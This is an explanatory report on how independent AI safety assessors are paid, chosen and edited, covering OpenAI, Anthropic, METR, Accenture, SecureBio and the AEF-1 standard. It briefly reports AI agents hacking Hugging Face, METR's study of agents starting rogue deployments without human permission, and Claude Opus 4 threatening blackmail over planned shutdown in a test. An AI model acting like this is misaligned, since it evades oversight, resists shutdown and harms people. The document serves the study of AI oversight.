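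Other redactions removed figures and some information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved. OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason. The training information is both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety, since a rival could copy the method and a reader might want to know whether it contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators also calculated that 7.5% of the agents' running time was missing from the records, but said this overstated how much activity was lost. Their reasons are redacted, so readers can't check the correction.

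According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. This assurance is useful because only someone who has seen the removed material can judge its importance. But the investigators negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe the redactions, so the company had some influence over the descriptions as well as the removals.

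OpenAI gave feedback on several drafts, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for being forthcoming.

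The footnote is unusually candid, but readers can't tell how much the edits mattered without seeing the earlier drafts. A change in emphasis can move a serious finding from the first page to the fortieth without changing its wording. The footnote's statement would also have been easier to find on the first page, beside the one about redactions. In a shorter post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes the scope and the absence of payment but leaves out OpenAI's right to redact and its influence on the editing, which readers of the short version also need to know.

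OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It ran to 37 pages and the outside report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI writes that the outside assessment informed its analysis. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

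### The dispute over editing rights

In September 2026 both companies promised outsiders more freedom than this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that assessors working inside the company could publish key findings "without editorial control". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Race Could Spin Out Of Control* reports that Anthropic kept the right to redact information that was private, sensitive for security or business reasons, or owned by third parties. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei added that the company could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

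In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what assessors could publish, Reuters reported in October. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One of them said Anthropic's position towards some assessors appeared to have changed by October 8. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

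Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that assessors it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that redacting confidential information was its standard practice, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

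The account of the talks depends on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some assessors' reports. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with the contract excerpts it published in 2025, which require written approval before any publication. OpenAI may have changed its terms or may use different ones for embedded evaluators. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in late September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, so the companies and assessors had to negotiate the terms themselves.

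### The case for each side

Developers have strong reasons to review reports before publication. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that cost enormous sums to develop, and could later work for a rival. Once a secret is published, neither a correction nor a lawsuit can make it secret again. Technology companies commonly restrict what outside firms can share. An assessor may also not recognise which details are valuable. For example, the number of agents in an experiment may look harmless, but a competitor could infer from it how much computing power the developer used. According to Reuters, the companies also discussed having staff observe embedded teams and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once.

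Developers can also argue that control over publication lets them share more in private. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which it probably would not have done if the investigators had been free to publish them. Without protection for their secrets, developers might show outsiders so little that independent reports would contain few findings worth publishing.

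Assessors reply that people want an outside report because they don't want to rely on the developer's word. If the developer approves the text, readers are relying on its word again. Trade secrets and safety information also overlap, as the redaction about the main model's training shows. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. So even a developer acting in good faith may remove information that readers need to judge the risk.

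A right to refuse publication can also influence a report even if nobody uses it, because authors who expect an objection may soften a sentence before the developer sees it. The Hugging Face investigators' footnote is direct evidence that concern about developers' reactions can affect such choices, even among people who took no payment. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In an open letter that had more than 200 signatures by October, the AI Evaluator Forum demands independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

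Assessors given confidential access can still publish criticism. Anthropic shared non-public material about its February 2026 risk report for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concluded that the risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This case doesn't show how common such criticism is, because the public never sees the assessments that developers block.

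The developers' arguments justify removing specific secrets, but not controlling a report's conclusions, emphasis or tone. They don't justify Anthropic's approval right over new firms either, since the developer can correct a new assessor's factual errors through comments and remove accidental disclosures through redaction. A new firm also has the most to lose if its first report displeases the developer. A fairer arrangement would give the developer a fixed period to identify secrets and errors, require a reason for each removal, and send disputes to someone neither side controls.

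### The terms of November

OpenAI's November agreements with its four embedded assessors partly address this problem. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts. But OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, which could leave readers unable to check it.

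The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken memories, but it also lets the company block testimony that may be the only evidence of a problem by declining to confirm it.

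Critics also object to the limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and can request statements about things they have learned informally.

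Apollo plans to publish two reports from its four months at OpenAI. If it lists every redaction with the reason OpenAI gave, and every time OpenAI declined a request for confirmation, readers can judge how the company used these rights.

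## Who pays, chooses and admits the assessor

OpenAI had to choose Apollo Research and give it access before Apollo could negotiate over redactions. The developer of the customer-service agent has the same power over its own assessor. It chose the firm, pays the fee, allowed three days of access and will decide whether to hire the firm again. A conflict of interest is a tie of money, access, career or friendship that could bias an assessor's judgement. Such a tie can influence an assessment even if nobody writes a false sentence. An assessor who hopes to keep a client may start with the easy attacks, interpret an ambiguous transcript in the client's favour, or decide on the third afternoon that the team has done enough.

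### Seven ties, and what disclosure does about them

| Tie | How it can bend a report | What disclosure cures | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and repeat business | The assessor drops a borderline finding to keep the client. | Readers learn how much of the assessor's income comes from the developer. | The assessor still needs the income. |
| The developer's choice of assessor | The developer hires the firm least likely to find trouble. | Readers can ask which other firms it considered. | The tougher firms still don't run the test. |
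| Access the developer can withdraw | The assessor avoids findings that might end the access. | Readers learn who can end it, and how quickly. | The developer can still end it. |
| Free computing | The assessor comes to depend on a gift. | Readers learn its size and conditions. | The assessor may be unable to afford the tests without it. |
| Other contracts | A harsh finding would hurt another part of the assessor's business. | Readers know to check favourable conclusions more carefully. | Staff still know which clients matter to their employer. |
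| Future jobs | Staff avoid offending a company they may want to join. | Readers can see past jobs and current applications. | Nobody can register a hope they haven't acted on. |
| Friendships | The assessor accepts a friend's explanation without checking it. | Readers can ask for a reviewer who has no such tie. | The assessor still trusts the friend. |

Repeat business can be worth far more to an assessor than the fee for any one job. Suppose an assessor charges $50,000 per report and expects to write one every quarter for five years, which makes the client worth $1 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 10 percentage points, it costs the assessor $100,000 on average, twice the fee for the report.

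The choice of assessor can distort the results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five firms could test the customer-service agent, and their chances of finding the order-number trick are 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. A firm chosen at random would have a 58% chance of finding it. A developer who has read the firms' earlier work could hire the fifth one and get an honest report with an 80% chance of missing the fault.

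Developers can also use access as a reward. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and the higher tiers bring more information and more freedom to publish. SecureBio is on the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review. Starting a new partner on a small task is sensible, but it means SecureBio is judging the company that will decide whether to give it more access. Because the arrangement is public, readers can see whether Anthropic refuses to expand access after a critical review, but they can't see any criticisms SecureBio might have held back.

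### A map of who funds the evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 by outside organisations, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the outside funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

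Concentrated funding makes agreement between assessors less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that any report is wrong. Two assessors that depend on the same foundation for funding may share its assumptions about which risks deserve attention, but a board that receives matching opinions from them will usually treat those opinions as separate checks.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk, and the same names recur on their boards. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and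 ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a new and small field, and people who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems. These careers don't show that anyone changed a finding, but they are a reason to ask for at least one reviewer from outside this network.

The map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses any evaluation that a developer commissioned and then left out of its system card, and any donor who stayed anonymous. Friendships and hopes of a future job don't appear in funding records. The totals also count a short question set and a long investigation equally. Most importantly, the map can't show whether money changed a result. To test that, researchers would have to give the same system to assessors with different funders and compare their findings.

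### METR's account of its own incentives

METR writes that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Philanthropists supply most of its money, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, AI companies give it significant amounts of free computing. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that this computing and its work on non-public models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

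METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes what a cordial relationship between an assessor and the companies it assesses can involve. METR studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

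METR then lists what it conceded. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without public notice. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR set a relatively high bar for objecting. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR attributes several of these choices to its need for good relationships with companies, and stands by its conclusions.

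Some of this is ordinary good practice, since an assessor shouldn't publish a claim it can't defend. Letting a company withdraw unannounced is more troubling, because a fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and left without readers ever knowing. The decision to avoid comparisons is also unhelpful to a business choosing between two of these suppliers, which needs a comparison.

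*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside, that free tokens are worth cash because the companies sell tokens, and that Anthropic can remove METR at any time. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence from Anthropic's investors and staff.

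The points about computing and access are strong, and METR concedes much of both. Long agent tests are expensive, so an assessor that lost its free computing might have to drop whole lines of work. Gyges' argument about donations is weaker. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits there is no proof of one.

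METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, as in its review of the company's February risk report, so the ties don't dictate its conclusions. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessment teams and said the company could not veto their findings, which removes one form of pressure. But METR's access still depends on Anthropic's invitation, and disclosure cannot change that.

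### Anthropic, Accenture and Faculty

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is in charge of the work, which includes attacking models, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

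Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies created the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps other businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture agreed to train about 30,000 staff for it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. By September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, no customer had a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for some common business use, it would be advising Accenture's clients against buying something that Accenture, its parent company, sells them.

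The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions for independence. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture does not meet the second condition.

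Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for a better arrangement. It agrees that pooled or government sources should provide the money in the long run, but funds Accenture directly because no settled system exists. It argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the partnership isn't exclusive, and Anthropic was already talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would pay for themselves. Neither company has publicly answered questions about the conflict itself. When NPR asked, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to the two press releases, which did not address it.

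Accenture can survive the loss of one evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit can, and it comes from outside the social circle that critics of METR complain about. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI. This may stop Accenture from favouring Anthropic over OpenAI, but Accenture would still have a reason to avoid finding that frontier models in general are unready for some kind of work, because that would hurt its business with both companies.

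Putting Faculty in charge could separate the evaluators from the sales staff. To check that the separation is real, a director at Anthropic could ask whether anyone at Faculty has a bonus linked to sales of Claude, who at Accenture can overrule a finding, and whether a dispute over the commercial contract could end the evaluation contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture has done nothing comparable, but its incentive has the same structure.

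### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of whether such incentives matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their emissions and send the readings to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, while the rest kept the old system.

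For the plants in the new system, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution moderately, by about a fifth of the standard deviation between plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for much of the fall. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the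 improvement came from the arrangement and not from choosing more honest auditors.

Plants were chosen for the new system by chance, so the improvement can be attributed to the package as a whole. It can't be divided between random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all three. The effect of the accuracy bonus is also hard to isolate, because the bonus was introduced for all of those plants in the same year. A developer that copied only the central pool would have no basis for expecting an 80% fall in false reports.

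The result may also not fully carry over to AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, but an AI agent may have changed by then, and its answers vary between runs even if it hasn't. Back-checkers of an AI assessment would do better to rescore the stored transcripts and lookup logs, then rerun some trials on a preserved version of the agent. The regulator also read the reports and could punish the plants. Many AI assessments are not read by anyone with that power, so more truthful reports might not lead developers to fix anything.

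### Central funds and independent assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose a central fund for AI assessments. The leading developers would pay in, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI. Top companies were then investing $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding.

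A formula protects the fund better than voluntary gifts would, because a company can't cut its contribution after a bad report. The sums also look affordable, since the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture averages $200 million a year, four times the top of the proposed range. Koivula and Tlaie published their plan in July 2025, so developers had more than a year to start a fund before Anthropic explained that it was paying Accenture directly because no pooled source existed.

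A central fund has its own weaknesses. If it paid for most assessments, it would become the one client that no assessor could risk displeasing, and the funding map already shows too few sources. Developers could also influence it through seats on its board. Several funds, or multi-year grants that continue whatever the findings, would reduce both problems. These measures would not give assessors access to developers' systems, so the contributions need to come with a binding promise of access.

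A third party can assign the assessor so that the developer doesn't choose it. In the example with five firms, a random draw raised the chance of finding the leak from 20% to 58% without improving any of the firms. The developer should be able to object to a particular firm for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but not to propose a replacement. The draw should be limited to firms qualified for the job, because a purely random draw could send a chemistry specialist to test a customer-service agent. A legal duty to have an audit doesn't by itself take the choice away from the developer. The Illinois law that Charnock and colleagues quote requires large developers to "retain" an independent auditor, which leaves the choice with them, although the law also restricts the auditor's financial interests.

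Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for a favourable auditor. If every auditor must ask for the same access, time and right to publish, a developer gains nothing by picking the one that asks for least. This would help assessors who now negotiate alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to them. Brundage and colleagues also propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Several of the group work at organisations that would do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, but the rules would also bind them.

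Some assessors refuse payment from the companies they assess. Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. This removes the fee as a conflict of interest, but someone else has to cover the cost, which Brundage and colleagues put at about $1 million or more for an audit with moderate assurance. Philanthropists may pay for a few such audits, but they are unlikely to pay for one at every large developer every year.

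Even an independent assessor can be of little use if the assignment is too narrow. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Rotation, cooling-off periods and pay

Rotation means replacing the assessor after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for assessors who work with a single company, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. It limits how much an assessor can earn from repeat business and brings in someone who hasn't already accepted the developer's explanations. But a new team needs time to learn the systems, which is a serious drawback when the whole assessment lasts four days. Rotation also does little if only two firms can do the work, because each can expect the client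 to return. A developer could keep some continuity by changing the lead assessor first and the rest of the team a year later.

A cooling-off period is a gap that people must leave between working for a developer and assessing it, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions. Requiring a gap before former developer staff can become assessors excludes little expertise. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding the organisation in 2022, so even a three-year gap would have ended by now. Requiring a gap after people leave an assessor is more expensive, since few will take a nonprofit salary if it bars them from the best-paid jobs in their field for a year or two afterwards. The assessor may have to pay them for the gap. Some ties also remain after a gap. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often hold shares they can't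 sell yet, so they need a separate rule that keeps them off assessments of that company until they have sold. For friendships, the only practical rule is to assign somebody else.

The ban on payment that depends on the findings is the easiest remedy to adopt because it costs nothing and excludes almost nobody, but it needs careful wording. Gujarat's auditors earned more when a second team confirmed their readings, whether the readings were good or bad for the plant. A ban should allow this because it rewards accuracy. Bounties for safety flaws do depend on the finding, but they reward people for reporting problems, so the risk is exaggeration rather than silence. The ban can't prevent the unwritten version, in which a developer pays the agreed fee for a harsh report and never hires the assessor again.

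### Too few assessors

All these rules exclude potential assessors, who are already scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Most of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. A strict ban on commercial ties would also exclude large consulting firms, which are among the few organisations that could supply hundreds of assessors quickly.

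The objection is a good reason not to apply every rule to everyone at once, but some rules should still apply, because an assessor who can't be believed adds little even when the work is competent. Some measures need hardly any extra people. Exclusions can apply to individuals, so that one engineer's old job at OpenAI doesn't disqualify a whole firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the expertise, and an independent lead could use the same structure to supervise specialists who have ties. Back-checks also need few extra people. If a second team rechecks a random 20% of results and an assessor has slanted five of them, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that the team rechecks at least one of the five.

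Independence matters more when an assessor reports no problems than when it reports one. Readers can check a reported leak in the transcripts, even if the assessor's firm also sells the customer-service agent, but if that firm reports no leaks, they have to trust that it looked hard. Because few independent assessors are available, developers and regulators should use them first where a reassuring result would decide a release or close a serious finding. Assessors with disclosed ties can keep searching for faults.

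## What assessors owe their readers

An assessor with no ties to the developer can still mislead readers. The firm that tested the customer-service agent might send staff who don't understand the system, leave out the trials that went badly, or accept a job too small to answer the question. It could truthfully state that it has no conflicts of interest without revealing any of these problems.

### Seven duties and how to detect a breach

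| Duty | A breach in the customer-service case | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Work within one's competence | Nobody on the team speaks French, but the report calls the agent safe in French. | A French speaker rescores a sample of the transcripts. |
| Fix methods before seeing results | After six leaks, the assessor decides that only a full address counts as a leak, which leaves two. | Somebody outside the team holds a dated copy of the test plan and compares the scoring rules. |
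| Report unfavourable and null results | The assessor runs 260 trials and reports 200. | The developer's server logs show 260 conversations. |
| Keep records | The assessor deletes the transcripts after sending the report. | A reader with access asks for trial 117. |
| State limits | The report omits that the test lasted three days and used only English. | A reviewer compares the conclusions with the dates and languages in the transcripts. |
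| Correct errors publicly | The assessor learns of a seventh leak and replaces the report on its website without a note. | A reader compares the new file with an archived copy. |
| Refuse work that cannot support a conclusion | The developer offers half a day, and the assessor runs 20 trials and signs a statement that the agent is "secure". | By the rule of three, 20 clean trials can't exclude a leak rate of 15%. |

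The server logs are useful because the assessor's files can't show what the assessor deleted. But the developer holds those logs and has no reason to mention 60 missing trials that made its product look bad. A regulator or a second assessor would have to ask for the logs.

Changing the method afterwards can create false alarms as well as hide problems. If an assessor tries ten ways of scoring a harmless system, and each independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Assessors should still investigate surprises. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for Federal Program Evaluation* (2017), Jean Grossman of Princeton argued that evaluators should be free to explore why a result occurred, as long as they mark which parts of a study are confirmatory. For F-07, the assessor should label the 16% leak rate as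 exploratory.

Tests for "scheming", in which researchers check whether a model secretly acts against people's wishes, have often fallen short here. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 AISI criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and inviting exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers gave models invented emails from a man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Most news coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly, removing the model's other options as they went.

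The researchers defend such demonstrations as a way to learn what a model will do under specific conditions. That is a good reason to run the test, but a reader also needs to know how many scenarios the researchers tried and what the model did in the same scenario without the threat of shutdown. For F-07, a control would be the same 37 scripts with the order numbers removed. If those scripts produced leaks just as often, the order numbers would not be the cause.

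METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a better example of stating limits. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also disclosed that Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates, and that its team had some disagreements. Apollo Research has similarly promised, in terms that Mowshowitz quotes, that its reports on its work at OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess.

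The duty to refuse work is the hardest to check, because a refusal produces no report. The assessor loses the fee, and the developer may hire someone less careful. Assessors could make refusals visible by publishing how many jobs they declined each year and why, without naming the clients.

### What AEF-1 requires

*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), from the AI Evaluator Forum, turns several of these duties into a voluntary standard. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for assessors to complete. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it meets each of the five parts.

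| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions close to the one on release, asks for versions without safety training or filters, and reports any access that was insufficient | Whether the tested version matches the one in the developer's system card |
| Conflicts of interest | Accepts no funding that depends on results, allows no developer to control its work, and discloses funding and other conflicts | Whether public records show ties that the report omits |
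| Control of analysis | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports | Whether the report states who approved the text |
| Transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, results, model versions and access period | Whether another assessor could run a comparable test |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property | Whether the report explains how each removal affects the conclusions |

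Clause 2.2 of the standard requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For other potential conflicts, clause 2.4 calls only for clear disclosure, so an assessor could have several and still comply.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes both clauses and argues that the standard is full of loopholes. One checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his earlier job. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

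One evaluator on METR's November assessment was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so apparently METR was open about the talks and the problem is that the question covers only simultaneous employment. A reader who looked only at the checklist would not have learned about the talks.

Clause 2.2 also covers only the developer under assessment. It wouldn't stop a competitor from controlling the assessor, although the assessor would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. This could matter for Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist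 with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The checklist could cover the past four years instead of the present, and job offers as well as jobs. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an assessor's hope of future access. A longer checklist would help much less with that, because the developer still decides whom to invite back.

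The forum's September letter lists three early adopters. Transluce used the standard when assessing how chatbots behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio follows it in every model assessment. The letter says that conditions like these should be "standardized, codified, and enforced", but it doesn't specify who would enforce them or what the penalty would be. For now, the main risk for an adopter that breaks AEF-1 appears to be public criticism like Bak-Coleman's.

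AEF-1 doesn't bind developers either. When OpenAI allowed four business days instead of the 20 that the standard says are often necessary, SecureBio responded by narrowing its work and disclosing the shortfall.

### How SecureBio protects its tests

SecureBio adds several practices of its own to AEF-1, mostly to stop developers from training a model to pass its tests. It forbids them to train on any part of a test, but it doesn't rely on the ban alone.

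Comparing a model's scores on private tasks (the "holdout set") with its scores on the ordinary tasks can reveal whether it was trained on the ordinary ones, if the private set is large enough. For example, a model might solve 160 of 200 ordinary tasks (80%) and 33 of 50 private ones (66%). The gap is 14 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 28, so chance could just about explain it. With 200 private tasks and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 5 and 23 points. The assessor would then have good reason to suspect that the model had been trained on some of the ordinary tasks.

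The private tasks might also just be harder. To check, the assessor could run an older model whose training ended before anyone outside saw the questions. If the older model shows the same gap, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

Another precaution is the "canary string", a unique sequence of characters placed in the test files. If the string turns up on a public website, or a model can reproduce it, the test has probably leaked. An honest developer can also use it to filter the test out of its training data. But the string doesn't help if someone copies a question without it, so SecureBio also looks for leaked tasks.

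SecureBio's policy of giving developers only summary scores suits a test of dangerous knowledge, where the developer mainly needs to know how capable the model is. It would be wrong for F-07, because the engineers working on that finding need the six conversations. A developer who sees only summary scores also can't spot a badly written question or a wrong answer key, so the assessor should have another specialist check the questions and the key.

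Other test designers have adopted similar protections. The industry consortium MLCommons built its AILuminate test with reserve questions so it can rotate them. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts.

Besides publishing errata to its reports, SecureBio has promised a dated log of changes to its principles, so that readers can see if it relaxes a rule just before a difficult assessment. It publishes a separate report beside the developer's only where it considers disclosure appropriate, so readers can't distinguish an assessment it chose not to publish from one that never happened.

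That last practice may also conflict with SecureBio's newest arrangement. Reuters reports that assessors on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, including SecureBio, need approval to publish. If Anthropic refused approval because a finding was unfavourable, SecureBio would have to choose between its contract and its principles. It should say what it would do before this happens.

### What established auditors' codes add

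Auditors in older professions have similar duties and, in some cases, much stronger sanctions.

| Profession and code | Integrity | Objectivity | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditors: the international ethics code for accountants | Be honest, and refuse to be associated with information they believe is materially misleading | Don't let bias, conflicts of interest or undue influence compromise judgement | In many countries, regulators and professional bodies can fine auditors, suspend them or bar them from the work |
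| Internal auditors: *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) | Tell the truth even when it is unwelcome, which the standards call "professional courage" | Don't give assurance on activities they were responsible for in the past 12 months | The Institute of Internal Auditors can withdraw a certificate, but people can often do the job without one |
| US government auditors: the Yellow Book | Keep the work factual and nonpartisan | Be independent in mind and in appearance | Outside reviewers examine each audit organisation at least every three years, and auditors must disclose in the report any requirement they did not follow |

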